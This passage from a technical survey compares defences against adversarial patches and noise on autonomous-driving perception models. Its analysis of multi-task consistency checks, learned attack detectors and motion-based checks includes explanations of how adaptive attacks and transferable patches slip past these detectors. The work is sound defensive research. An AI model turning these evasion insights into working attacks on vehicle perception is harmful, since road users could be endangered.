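| APEX | 6.9–9.2 s | 208–276 | Wang and colleagues |

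Only the simple filters fit within the interval, and even they use more than half of it before the perception model starts. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds for PAD, at least five times as long as Wang and colleagues did, so runtimes depend heavily on the implementation. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, SAC took about 44 ms and NutNet about 71 ms. NutNet gave the best average protection and had one of the shortest runtimes, but it was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender.

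Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe PatchBlock as suitable for real-time use. It runs on the CPU while the perception model runs on the GPU, so the two can process different images at once. In their person-detection tests, it ran fastest on a powerful laptop and slowest on a small embedded board. A 1280×720 driving image has more than five times as many pixels as their test images. If the running time grows in proportion to the pixel count, PatchBlock would take 1.7 to 7.4 seconds per frame.

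More hardware does not necessarily shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues cut APEX's average time to 1.21 seconds per image by processing separate images in parallel on eight graphics cards, but each image still takes about seven seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 100 m in that time. With DiffPIR, it would travel 14 to 28 m before it could react to what the camera had seen.

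## Comparing the outputs of two perception tasks

Patch removal and diffusion are mostly slow because they have to find or restore the altered pixels. An attack detector can instead check whether the outputs of two perception tasks are consistent, without changing the image. If a segmentation model outlines a stop sign and the object detector finds nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Many driving systems already run several perception tasks on each frame, so the comparison itself adds little computation.

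Attackers usually compute an adversarial pattern from the gradient of one model, so a second model will not necessarily make the same mistake. A disagreement between the two models' outputs can therefore trigger an alarm, but it does not show which model is wrong.

### Comparing edges

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents an early, edge-based version of this defence. The outline of a parked car should appear as a change of colour in the camera image, a jump in distance in the depth map and a change of class in the segmentation. A single network produces the depth map and the segmentation. Its shared encoder turns the image into features, which two separate decoders turn into depth and classes.

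The attack detector extracts edges by comparing each pixel with its vertical and horizontal neighbours. For segmentation, the edge value is 1 where two neighbours have different classes and 0 elsewhere. For depth, the detector uses inverse distance, so a jump from 5 m to 10 m counts far more than one from 50 m to 55 m.

It then compares the edge maps in pairs (image with segmentation, image with depth, segmentation with depth) using structural similarity, or SSIM. For two small windows a and b, the usual formula is:

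SSIM(a,b) = (2mₐm_b + c₁)(2s_ab + c₂) / ((mₐ² + m_b² + c₁)(sₐ² + s_b² + c₂))

Here m is the mean of a window, s² is its variance, and s_ab is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The overall score is the average over all windows.

Even clean images score low. On KITTI, a set of recorded driving images, the average score was 0.21 for image and segmentation, 0.36 for image and depth, and 0.44 for segmentation and depth. Shadows and surface textures create edges in the image that should not appear in either output. Klingner and colleagues therefore use clean images to set a separate threshold for each score, and raise the alarm if at least two of the three scores fall below their thresholds.

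The thresholds were chosen to give a false positive rate of 5%. If the three checks erred independently, each could wrongly flag 13.5% of clean images and the vote would still flag only 5%. But their errors are probably linked, because any two of the checks share an edge map.

The team also added a term to the training loss that rewards matching edges. This raised the detection rate, averaged over six strengths of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 53% to 59% on KITTI and from 70% to 75% on Cityscapes, another set of street images. The depth check alone reached 73% on Cityscapes, so the other two checks added little there.

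### Detection rates by attack and strength

The table gives the percentage of altered images that triggered the alarm, first on KITTI and then on Cityscapes. Strength is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255. For FGSM, which changes every pixel value by the same amount, a strength of 4 corresponds to a perturbation bound of 4/255.

| Alteration | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
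|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12 / 49 | 49 / 99 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6 / 4 | 6 / 11 | 12 / 65 | 99 / 100 |
| FGSM | 11 / 43 | 42 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| BIM | 7 / 38 | 28 / 86 | 74 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| PGD | 5 / 37 | 31 / 85 | 71 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Orthogonal PGD | 9 / 37 | 26 / 89 | 62 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is closely related to PGD. Other researchers designed the Orthogonal PGD attack to fool a model and its attack detector at the same time.

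The detector almost always flagged strong noise but often missed weak noise. On KITTI, it flagged 5% of images attacked with PGD at strength 2, no higher than its rate on clean images. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at strengths up to 4 can badly mislead the network without being detected. They propose using the detector for strong noise and a more robust model for noise below a strength of about 4 to 8.

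Gaussian noise was at least as easy to detect as PGD at every strength in the table, although it was not optimised to harm the model. The check therefore probably responds in part to the noise itself, which adds fine edges to smooth surfaces such as sky and road. If so, a camera's own sensor noise at night might also trigger it, a risk the tests do not measure. On KITTI, the thresholds were set on the same 200 validation images used for the test, so the 5% rate was chosen rather than measured on new images.

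None of the tests used a patch. Salt-and-pepper noise comes closest, because it turns scattered pixels fully dark or bright. At strength 8, it changes only about 0.3% of the values, assuming brightness is evenly spread, and it triggered the alarm in only 12% of KITTI images. But scattered dots differ from a patch in shape, and they may also have done little harm to the outputs.

Klingner and colleagues warn that the method might work less well on local changes. The averaging explains why, because a small patch has little effect on a score taken over the whole image. If a patch covers 1% of the image and reduces the similarity of the segmentation and depth edges there from 0.44 to zero, the score for the whole image falls only from 0.440 to about 0.436.

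They suggest checking separate regions of the image, which would make a local disagreement easier to see but create more opportunities for false alarms. With 50 independent regions and a false positive rate of 5% in each, 92% of clean images would trigger at least one alarm. To keep the rate for the whole image at 5%, each region could raise a false alarm on only about one in a thousand clean images.

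### Matching boxes with masks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare objects instead of edges. This Qualcomm team is not the one that tested filters on OpenPilot. They pair an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which gives each object a box, a label and a mask that outlines it. They say the method works wherever in the image the attacker makes the change.

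A detection from one model matches a detection from the other if their boxes overlap by more than a set amount, such as 50%, and their labels agree. Let M be the number of matches, D the number of objects reported by the object detector and S the number reported by the segmentation model. Each model then has its own ratio:

C_det = M / D and C_seg = M / S

The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two ratios:

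C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Substituting the ratios gives M²/(DS) for the product and M(D + S)/(DS) for the sum. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

C = 2M / (D + S)

C is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of detections by both models. If each model reports 20 objects and 18 of them match, C is 36/40, or 0.90. The attack detector raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues conclude from the spread of scores for one object detector that a threshold of 0.75 would produce false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks, but they do not recommend a value in between.

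The formula gives 0/0 when neither model detects anything, as can happen on an empty road, and the published algorithm has no explicit rule for that case. C also counts every detection equally, whatever its confidence, so the result depends on how many low-confidence boxes each model keeps.

The second point may explain an odd result. Mask2Former predicted very many objects even on clean images, which Chen and colleagues attribute to poor performance. Yet its clean mAP of 21.0 was the highest of their five segmentation models. Low-confidence boxes do little harm to mAP, which ranks boxes by confidence, but each unmatched box lowers C. A stricter confidence cut-off might have helped more than a different model.

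### Results on 30 pairs of models

The Qualcomm team tested all 30 pairings of six object detectors with five segmentation models. They attacked each of the eleven models in turn on 1,000 clean images from BDD100K, using 40 rounds of PGD and a bound of 16/255. Every pair reached an AUC above 85%, whichever of its two models was attacked. Most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

The best pairs had similar designs, such as Faster R-CNN with Mask R-CNN, both on ResNet backbones. The backbone is the large first part of a network, which extracts image features that smaller parts then turn into boxes or masks. The next table shows how much an attack on one model damaged others, with all figures given as mAP in per cent.

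| Model and backbone | Clean images | Attack on Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Attack on Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 8.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 almost disabled Mask R-CNN, which performs a different task on the same type of backbone. It did much less damage to a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, likewise found that attacks transfer more easily between models that differ in their later parts than between models with different backbones.

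The pairs most likely to fail together were the best at revealing an attack. Chen and colleagues explain that the noise transfers between the models but scrambles their outputs differently. When the attack targeted Faster R-CNN, that model reported far more non-existent objects than Mask R-CNN did, especially riders and motorcycles. If one model reports 100 objects, the other reports 40 and only five match, C is (2 × 5)/(100 + 40), or about 0.07.

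Transfer cannot be the whole explanation. In another pair, an attack on the segmentation model lowered the object detector's mAP from 29.8 to 18.2, and the average C was only 0.06, so models can evidently disagree strongly when only one has failed badly. Similar models also agree more often on clean images, which makes disagreement easier to notice and may account for much of their advantage.

The 99.9% figure applies to strong noise. The team also tested bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and reports that the AUC rises with noise strength, but shows those AUC values only as curves. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, mAP fell from 30.2% on clean images to 28.4% at 1/255, 25.4% at 2/255, 18.7% at 4/255, 4.2% at 8/255 and 0.18% at 16/255. The model had therefore lost more than a third of its mAP by 4/255, where the attack detector is less reliable than at 16/255.

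The weaker attacks may also have done less damage than they could have. Li and colleagues tested three attacks with a bound of 8/255 on an undefended Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, and each reduced its AP50 from 80.4% to 0.2% or less. They used different photographs, so the results are not directly comparable. But they also found that the step size of PGD matters a great deal, and Chen and colleagues do not report the step size they used.

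### One hidden object in a busy street

Full-image noise tends to disturb many detections at once. A patch may need to hide only one. Suppose both models see 20 objects and agree on all of them, and then a patch hides a stop sign from the object detector. The object detector now reports 19 objects, the segmentation model still reports 20, and 19 of them match:

C = 2 · 19 / (19 + 20) = 38/39 ≈ 0.97

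This is higher than 0.91, the Qualcomm team's average on clean images for one of their pairs. Any threshold low enough to accept an average clean image would therefore also accept this one, even though the vehicle's object detector has missed a stop sign. If the patch changed the sign's label instead of hiding the sign, C would be 38/40, or 0.95.

The example slightly favors the attacker, because real models rarely agree on everything. If each model makes 22 detections and 20 of them match, C is 40/44, or 0.91. Hiding one of the matched objects lowers it to 38/43, or 0.88. This drop would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between images.

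The effect of one hidden object depends on how many others are in view:

| Objects both models would normally see | C after a patch hides one from the object detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.75, which the team considers high enough to cause false alarms, a patch that hides one object would trigger the alarm only in a scene with at most two objects. In a scene with 20 objects, the patch would have to hide nine. The method is therefore least sensitive to patches in busy traffic.

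A separate score for each object would remove this dilution. For each object that either model reports, the attack detector would look for a match in the other model's output. In the example, the stop sign has a mask but no matching box, so its score is 0 no matter how many cars surround it. The mismatch would also show where the problem is, and as a precaution, the planner could treat the sign as real while the models disagree.

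An alarm for every unmatched object would sound almost constantly. An average C of 0.91 means that roughly 9% of detections have no partner even on clean images, or about four per image with 44 detections in total. To limit these false alarms, the rule would have to ignore distant or doubtful objects, or wait until a mismatch persisted over several frames. No one has reported how many real patches it would then catch, and Chen and colleagues tested only the score for the whole image.

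### The road test with a printed stop sign

The direct evidence on patches comes from one road test. The Qualcomm team took a pattern from *ShapeShifter* (2018), which uses expectation over transformation to fool Faster R-CNN, and optimised it against their object detector. They printed a stop sign with the pattern and drove towards it from 50 m away. The test vehicle had a front camera and a medium-performance processor that ran both models and the attack detector.

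The object detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m. The segmentation model still found it at both distances, and the attack detector logged an alert. It did not send the alert anywhere else, so the test does not show how a vehicle would respond to one.

This shows that a printed pattern can make the outputs of the two tasks disagree and that the software can detect this while the vehicle is moving. The team describe a single sign and do not report how many approaches they made or how many frames raised the alarm, so the detection rate is unknown. They also report no drive past an ordinary stop sign, so the false positive rate on the road is unknown. They do not state the threshold or which pair of models they used.

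The number of other objects in view would matter as much as any of these. If the sign was the only object, missing it would lower C from 1 to 0, but with one parked car beside it, C would fall only to 0.67. A quiet test road would have been the easiest setting, and the result might not carry over to a crowded junction. The team could have tested patches in ordinary traffic by pasting them into the 1,000 BDD100K images, but it used those images only for full-image noise.

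### A patch that hides the sign from both models

The road test worked because the pattern did not transfer to the segmentation model. If it had, both models would have missed the sign. In the street with 20 objects, they would have detected the same 19, and C would have been 38/38, a perfect score of 1, even though both models missing the sign is the worst outcome for the vehicle.

This suggests that the team's advice on choosing models could weaken the defense against patches. Similar backbones worked best against noise that filled the outputs with errors, since two models seldom make the same errors. A patch that hides an object from both models leaves nothing to compare, and similar backbones presumably make that outcome more likely. This is an inference, as nobody has measured C under a hiding patch that transfers between the two tasks.

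Related experiments make the danger plausible. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) designed a texture that covers a whole car and makes object detectors miss it. They optimised the texture against YOLOv3 in a driving simulator, but it also reduced the AP50 for cars from 87.8% to 41.7% on Faster R-CNN and from 94.3% to 45.1% on Mask R-CNN.

The texture affected segmentation even more. MaX-DeepLab, a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, correctly labelled 90.7% of the car's pixels with normal paint, 78.2% with a random texture and 17.5% with the ACTIVE texture. In some images it labelled the car as road. The texture covers far more of an object than a sticker would, so a small patch may transfer less well. But YOLOv3 and MaX-DeepLab have very different designs, so choosing dissimilar models would not guarantee protection.

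Smaller patterns can transfer too, at least between object detectors. In simulated tests, the person-hiding patches in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) lowered average precision by at least 29% on every detector tested, regardless of which detector was used to design them.

An attacker who hides an object from both models also makes their outputs agree about it. The attacker could train one patch to suppress the sign in both outputs, or use full-image noise to do the same. The noise tests by Chen and colleagues raised the models' general error, which produced many false objects, so they don't show whether C would reveal noise that only removed one pedestrian from both outputs.

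A pair with different backbones looks like the better choice if the vehicle must deal with both kinds of attack, because a hiding patch would have to work on two less similar models. Such a pair is somewhat less sensitive to noise, but even the weakest pair stayed above an AUC of 85% at 16/255.

### Attackers who know about the comparison

Chen and colleagues did test noise designed to fool both models. Their joint attack runs PGD on the sum of the two models' losses. Their adaptive attack adds a term that rewards agreement:

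L_total = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_det and L_seg are the losses of the object detector and the segmentation model. L_con is the cosine similarity between the two models' candidate detections before each model discards its duplicates. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The weight β sets how much the attacker prioritizes agreement between the models over damage.

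| Attack | Object detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The accuracy figures match those for RetinaNet with a transformer backbone paired with Mask R-CNN on ResNet-50, which is not one of the best pairs. The joint attack made the two models' outputs more consistent than either single attack did, even though it included no reward for agreement. Under the adaptive attack, about half of all detections matched one from the other model, although both models were almost entirely wrong.

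The AUC fell as the weight β increased, but was still 0.95 at β = 0.995, the highest value. Chen and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective. But a vehicle needs a low false positive rate, and at such rates a detector with an AUC of 0.95 could miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about half of the attacked images at a false positive rate of 1%. With an AUC of 0.999, it would catch about 98%.

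A better attack might do more harm. The similarity term compares candidate detections, while C depends on the final boxes and labels, so the attacker was optimising only a rough substitute for C. The team admit that the loss function could be improved. Their attacker also destroyed nearly all accuracy in both models. An attacker who settled for causing fewer errors could probably keep C much closer to its normal level.

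Klingner and colleagues had more encouraging results with their own adaptive attack, which added edge consistency to the attacker's loss. At attack strength 8 on KITTI, the alarm caught 77% of attacked images when the loss gave consistency the largest weight, and 74% when the loss left it out. They argue that an attacker can't easily spoil the outputs while keeping their edges aligned with the image.

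But they go too far in concluding that an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the method. They tried only two weights, and they do not report whether the extra term raised the similarity scores. If it did not, the attack did not work as intended, and we learn little about the defence from it. The attack detector also missed 69% of KITTI images under ordinary PGD at strength 4, so an attacker at that strength would have little need to adapt.

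### Noticing an attack and surviving it

The Qualcomm team compared their method with RobustDet, which is meant to keep an object detector correct under attack. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) created RobustDet in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* to solve a problem with adversarial training. They found that a training step on attacked images often increased the error on clean ones, and vice versa. A model that used the same weights for both performed poorly on each.

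RobustDet therefore adjusts its weights to the image. A small network, the discriminator, first judges whether an image looks clean or attacked and produces a set of proportions π. RobustDet uses them to mix several stored versions of each convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that a network slides across an image:

θ = π₁θ₁ + π₂θ₂ + … + π_Mθ_M

Here θ₁ to θ_M are the M stored kernels, and θ is the kernel that processes the image. A fuller version also trains the features of an attacked image to contain enough information to reconstruct the clean image.

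Dong and colleagues tested the RobustDet defence only against full-image noise. Using the object detector SSD on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, they reported an mAP of 75.4% on clean images, only 2.1 points below the ordinary model. Under a PGD attack aimed at the labels, with a bound of 8/255, RobustDet scored 41.5% and the ordinary model 1.8%.

A simple change to the attack defeated RobustDet. Li and colleagues used the published code and weights and kept the same bound on pixel changes, but moved each pixel by a quarter of that bound in each round instead of the full amount. RobustDet's AP50 fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended model, while a model with ordinary adversarial training kept 20.7% in the same test. They found that RobustDet's discriminator recognised only large steps, so an attack could avoid detection by taking several small ones.

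RobustDet is thus a weak baseline, and the comparison also uses one term for two different measures. Chen and colleagues built RobustDet's adaptive kernels into Faster R-CNN and report a "detection rate" of 19% for RobustDet and 99.9% for their own method. The 99.9% is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, whereas the 19% is the share on which the boxes still match the true objects closely enough.

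Their attack detector would flag 999 of 1,000 attacked images. The unprotected Faster R-CNN would still have an mAP of 0.18% on those images, so the vehicle would have a warning but almost no correct boxes. RobustDet would give acceptable boxes on 190 images. A planner could not tell those from the other 810 unless it used the discriminator as an alarm, which the team did not test.

The two percentages therefore do not show which defence would make a vehicle safer. Neither method perceived much of the scene in this test, since the RobustDet version reached an mAP of only 6.2% under attack. Its clean mAP was 19.8%, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary model, and the team acknowledge that better training could improve both figures.

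Comparing size and speed is more informative. The two models in the Qualcomm system take up 350 MB and process 20 images a second. The RobustDet version takes up 643 MB, because its adaptive kernels are four times the normal size, and processes 11 images a second on the same hardware. At 20 images a second, each result takes about 50 ms if the system handles one image at a time. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m in that time, and almost 100 m in the time the slowest patch remover takes. Klingner and colleagues also reached 20 images a second with their shared network, on smaller images, and found that comparing edges added negligible overhead.

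A vehicle that already runs both tasks would only need to add box matching, while one with just an object detector would also need a second large model. Many designs save computing time by giving both tasks one shared backbone, but the Qualcomm team used a separate network for each task, so their results may not hold for shared-backbone designs. End-to-end driving systems are another obstacle because, as *AD²* (2026) points out, they often provide no boxes or classification scores to compare.

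## Attack detectors trained on examples

Developers can train a network to tell attacked images from clean ones using labeled examples of both. The network needs only the camera images and does not have to compare the outputs of two models, so it also works with end-to-end driving systems. It can be small and fast.

An attack detector trained on examples learns whatever separates the attacked images in its training set from the clean ones. A new attack may lack that feature, as small-step PGD did for RobustDet's discriminator. A high score on familiar attacks is therefore little evidence that the detector will catch new ones. A better test uses an attack that the developers left out of training.

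### Three attacks on two driving systems

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues tested three attacks and then built an attack detector trained on examples. Poltergeist aims sound at the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture. Electromagnetic signal injection disturbs the camera's circuits and leaves coloured stripes in the image. SNAL ("Steal Now, Attack Later") adds noise that makes an object detector report objects that aren't there. Only SNAL is full-image noise with a fixed bound, apparently 4/255 or 8/255. The team simulated all three attacks in software. They assumed the attacker cannot query the driving system or read its weights but can prepare the noise on a substitute model.

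They ran the attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, against the end-to-end systems Transfuser and Interfuser. The tests were closed-loop, which means that each steering or braking command changes what the cameras record next, so errors can build up. Both systems also use lidar, which the attacks left intact. Every drive followed the same 1,130 m route through dense traffic and received a driving score:

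driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty

The penalty starts at 1, and every violation multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Each cell below gives three scores, for when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
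| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, 4/255 | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, 8/255 | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Stripes, low severity | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
| Stripes, medium severity | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
| Stripes, high severity | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Continuous blur did the most consistent damage. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck, and Interfuser completed only 9% of the route. Even when the attacks altered only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second, Transfuser lost at least 40 points each time.

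The smaller differences mean little, because a single collision can lower a score to 60 and each cell seems to come from a single drive. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the drives with stripes but only 74.2 in the drive without an attack, where it was so cautious that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is partly random and suggest that the effect of the stripes depends on whether they happen to cover something important.

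Driving can also become less safe with little change in the score. With continuous ghost-object noise of 4/255, Interfuser scored 70, close to its clean result, but it ran a red light. It committed no violations on the clean drive.

### How AD² recognises an attack

The attack detector AD² takes six images at a time, from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A small image encoder turns each one into a list of 64 numbers. A spatial transformer then relates the lists from the three cameras, and a temporal transformer relates the two moments. Transformers do this through attention, which replaces each list with a weighted mixture of all of them. In the standard form:

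zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The network computes q, k and v from each list using learned weights, and d is the length of q. The weight aᵢⱼ controls how much list j contributes to the new version of list i. If descriptions of the same parked car from the left and centre cameras conflict, the new version can reflect that conflict. A final layer outputs one of four labels: clean, acoustic blur, electromagnetic stripes or ghost objects.

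Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of moments from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. They report an accuracy of 1.0, with no missed attacks or false alarms. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and is much faster than any other defence described so far. It takes 0.16 ms per pair on a workstation graphics card, about half a percent of the interval between frames at 30 frames a second.

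A detector with a perfect score on a test of this size could still raise false alarms. If its true false positive rate were 0.17%, it would have a 5% chance of raising none on the 1,780 clean pairs, assuming the pairs were independent. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce two false alarms a minute. The clean pairs also come from a single simulated route, so they include little of the glare, dirt and sensor noise of real driving.

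AD² probably does not rely mainly on consistency. The data included pairs in which only one of the two moments was under attack, and the correct label depended only on the second moment. A clean image followed by a blurred one counted as an attack, but the reverse order counted as clean. Detecting a change was therefore not enough, and AD² had to learn what each attack looks like. CyberDet, an older attack detector without the two transformers, reached 98.1% on the same test, which also suggests that most of the signal comes from the attacks' visible traces.

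### What the out-of-distribution test covers

The team also tested whether a method trained only on clean images could detect the attacks. They used kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in clean images and measures how much of a new image those patterns fail to explain. The method partly separated blurred images from clean ones, but it did not separate images with stripes or ghost objects. One version labelled every clean test pair as striped and was only 40% accurate.

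This result shows that two of the three attacks are hard to detect without examples. It does not show how AD² would respond to an attack missing from its training set, because AD² was trained on all three. Training it on two attacks and testing it on the third would have shown this.

Printed patches are a larger gap. AD² has no label for them, so it would have to assign an image with a doctored stop sign to one of its four categories, plausibly "clean". The training data also lacks ordinary PGD computed against the driving system, although the ghost-object noise is at least related to it.

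The team also did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be difficult because it would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns. This is reasonable for the blur and the stripes, but it does not apply to the ghost objects, because an attacker who can write that noise directly into the image could also optimise it to make AD² output "clean".

### Why a printed patch looks consistent

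A better set of labels would not remove the basic difficulty with patches. A check between frames or cameras looks for content that does not behave like part of the scene, but a printed patch really is part of the scene. In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance Z appears fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a patch of width w on a sign of width W at the same distance:

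patch width in image / sign width in image = (fw/Z) / (fW/Z) = w/W

A patch on a road sign keeps its proportion to the sign as the car approaches, because both grow in the image at the same rate. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.69 m between frames, so a sign 20 m away and the patch on it each grow by 3.6%. Two cameras with overlapping views also record the patch where the geometry of the scene predicts.

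Noise added to the image data does not follow this geometry. If the attacker recomputes it for every frame, it changes in ways that the car's motion cannot explain, while a fixed pattern stays in place as the street moves past. AdvIT, an older method, used this mismatch to detect noise in video through optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between frames. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) point out in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that AdvIT works only on noise with a small bound, because a patch designed to work on many images keeps the optical flow consistent.

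Even a consistent patch can have an inconsistent effect on the perception model. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) presents ADAV, which compares the object detector's output on the current frame with its output on an earlier one. If a patch enters the view between the two frames and hides objects from the detector, the outputs differ sharply. ADAV then uses gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to the change, which probably belong to the patch. It skips this step when the outputs agree, which saves time and leaves most clean frames unchanged.

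ADAV depends on an earlier frame that the patch has not affected. If the patch hides a pedestrian in both frames, the two outputs match and the second step never starts. This could easily happen when the car follows a lorry with a patch on its back, because the patch might stay in view for minutes.

Requiring several frames to agree doesn't help much either. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three driving systems that combine vision with a language model. The errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, so a rule that accepts a result after three to five matching frames would have accepted an incorrect result.

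### Checking how an object moves

PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement matches the class assigned by the object detector. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow, moves slowly and appears near the edge of the image, while a car's box is wider and often faster. PercepGuard learns these patterns from ordinary driving data, so it does not need examples of attacks.

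For each object, it takes a track B of N boxes, each described by its centre, height and width:

B = (b₁, …, b_N), with bᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ)

A recurrent neural network processes the boxes in order and predicts a class c′ from the track alone. PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from the class c that the object detector reported. If a patch on the back of a car makes the object detector call it a person, the track still looks like a car's.

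Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks using patches designed without knowledge of it, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Adaptive patches that also changed the shape of the boxes lowered the detection rate to 85.6%. Adding the vehicle's speed and its speed relative to the object raised that rate to 99% in simulation, because a "person" who keeps pace with a fast-moving car is implausible even if the box is narrow. In real-world tests with patches shown on a screen or projected onto a vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. This is much more physical evidence than the Qualcomm road test provides, since that test used a single printed sign.

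Other researchers found clearer limits to PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) compares it with the paper's own patch defence on 147 attacked sequences, built for the study, in which YOLOv3 mistook cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.781, and the paper's defence reached 0.812 to 0.834. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly without changing its class. PercepGuard flagged only four of 400 attacked scenes, which is below its false positive rate in the original tests.

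PercepGuard uses only the perception system's outputs, so in principle it can catch a wrong class whether a patch or full-image noise caused it. But it cannot check an object that the object detector never reports, such as a pedestrian hidden by a patch, because there is no track to check. Many of the patches that most threaten road users are designed to hide objects.

Later defences, such as VisionGuard (2024), also check motion or behaviour. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that adaptive attacks on their newer system need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on attacking object tracking. This makes evasion harder, but the extra strength may be a smaller obstacle for a printed patch, which has no bound on its pixel values, than for faint noise.

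### Patches missing from the training set

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) is the most direct test of learned patch detection. Kumar and Agarwal made 40,000 images by adding ten different patches to 4,000 clean photographs from ImageNet and COCO, another collection of everyday photographs. In their attack detectors, a network trained for ordinary image recognition turns each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses those features to predict whether the picture contains a patch.

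On a patch from the training set, the best combination averaged 99.3% accuracy on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. It used features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, with AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules.

Kumar and Agarwal then trained each attack detector on one patch and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for all ten patches. AdaBoost, the best method on patches seen in training, was among those that lost the most accuracy. A vision transformer with a simple linear classifier did best, averaging 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the training patch. On ImageNet, the same linear classifier with VGG16 features reached only 57% after training on the least useful patch, which is barely better than guessing if the test contained equal numbers of clean and patched images.

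An accuracy of 80% is far too low for driving. If errors were equally common on clean and attacked images, the attack detector would wrongly flag one clean image in five, or six a second at 30 frames a second. Training on only one patch is a harsh test, and training on more would probably help, as it did for the patch removers that Zheng and colleagues retrained. Still, accuracy fell from 99% on familiar patches to below 80% on new ones, so testing only on familiar patches can greatly overstate how well a detector works.

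The dataset also includes Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resembles natural camera faults rather than noise an attacker would design. When Kumar and Agarwal added this noise to the test images, accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell by another five to six points, to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. Adding random noise to the training images made no visible difference. With the best training patch, accuracy on unfamiliar patches with noise was about 80% whether or not the training images were noisy.

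These results do not show whether one attack detector can recognise both patches and adversarial noise. An attacker could optimise the noise to make a patched image's features look clean, which random noise would do only by chance. The attack detectors also did not have to find noise, because a noisy image without a patch counted as clean. An attack detector for both threats would have to flag some noisy images and ignore others. Kumar and Agarwal leave optimised noise to future work.

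They also report that patches and noise together do more harm than patches alone. YOLOv8's mAP, for example, fell from 36.7 on clean images to 33.4 with a patch and 15.9 with a patch and noise. The comparison does not include noise alone, so noise by itself may have caused most of the drop from 33.4 to 15.9.

### Finding patches by comparing them with known ones

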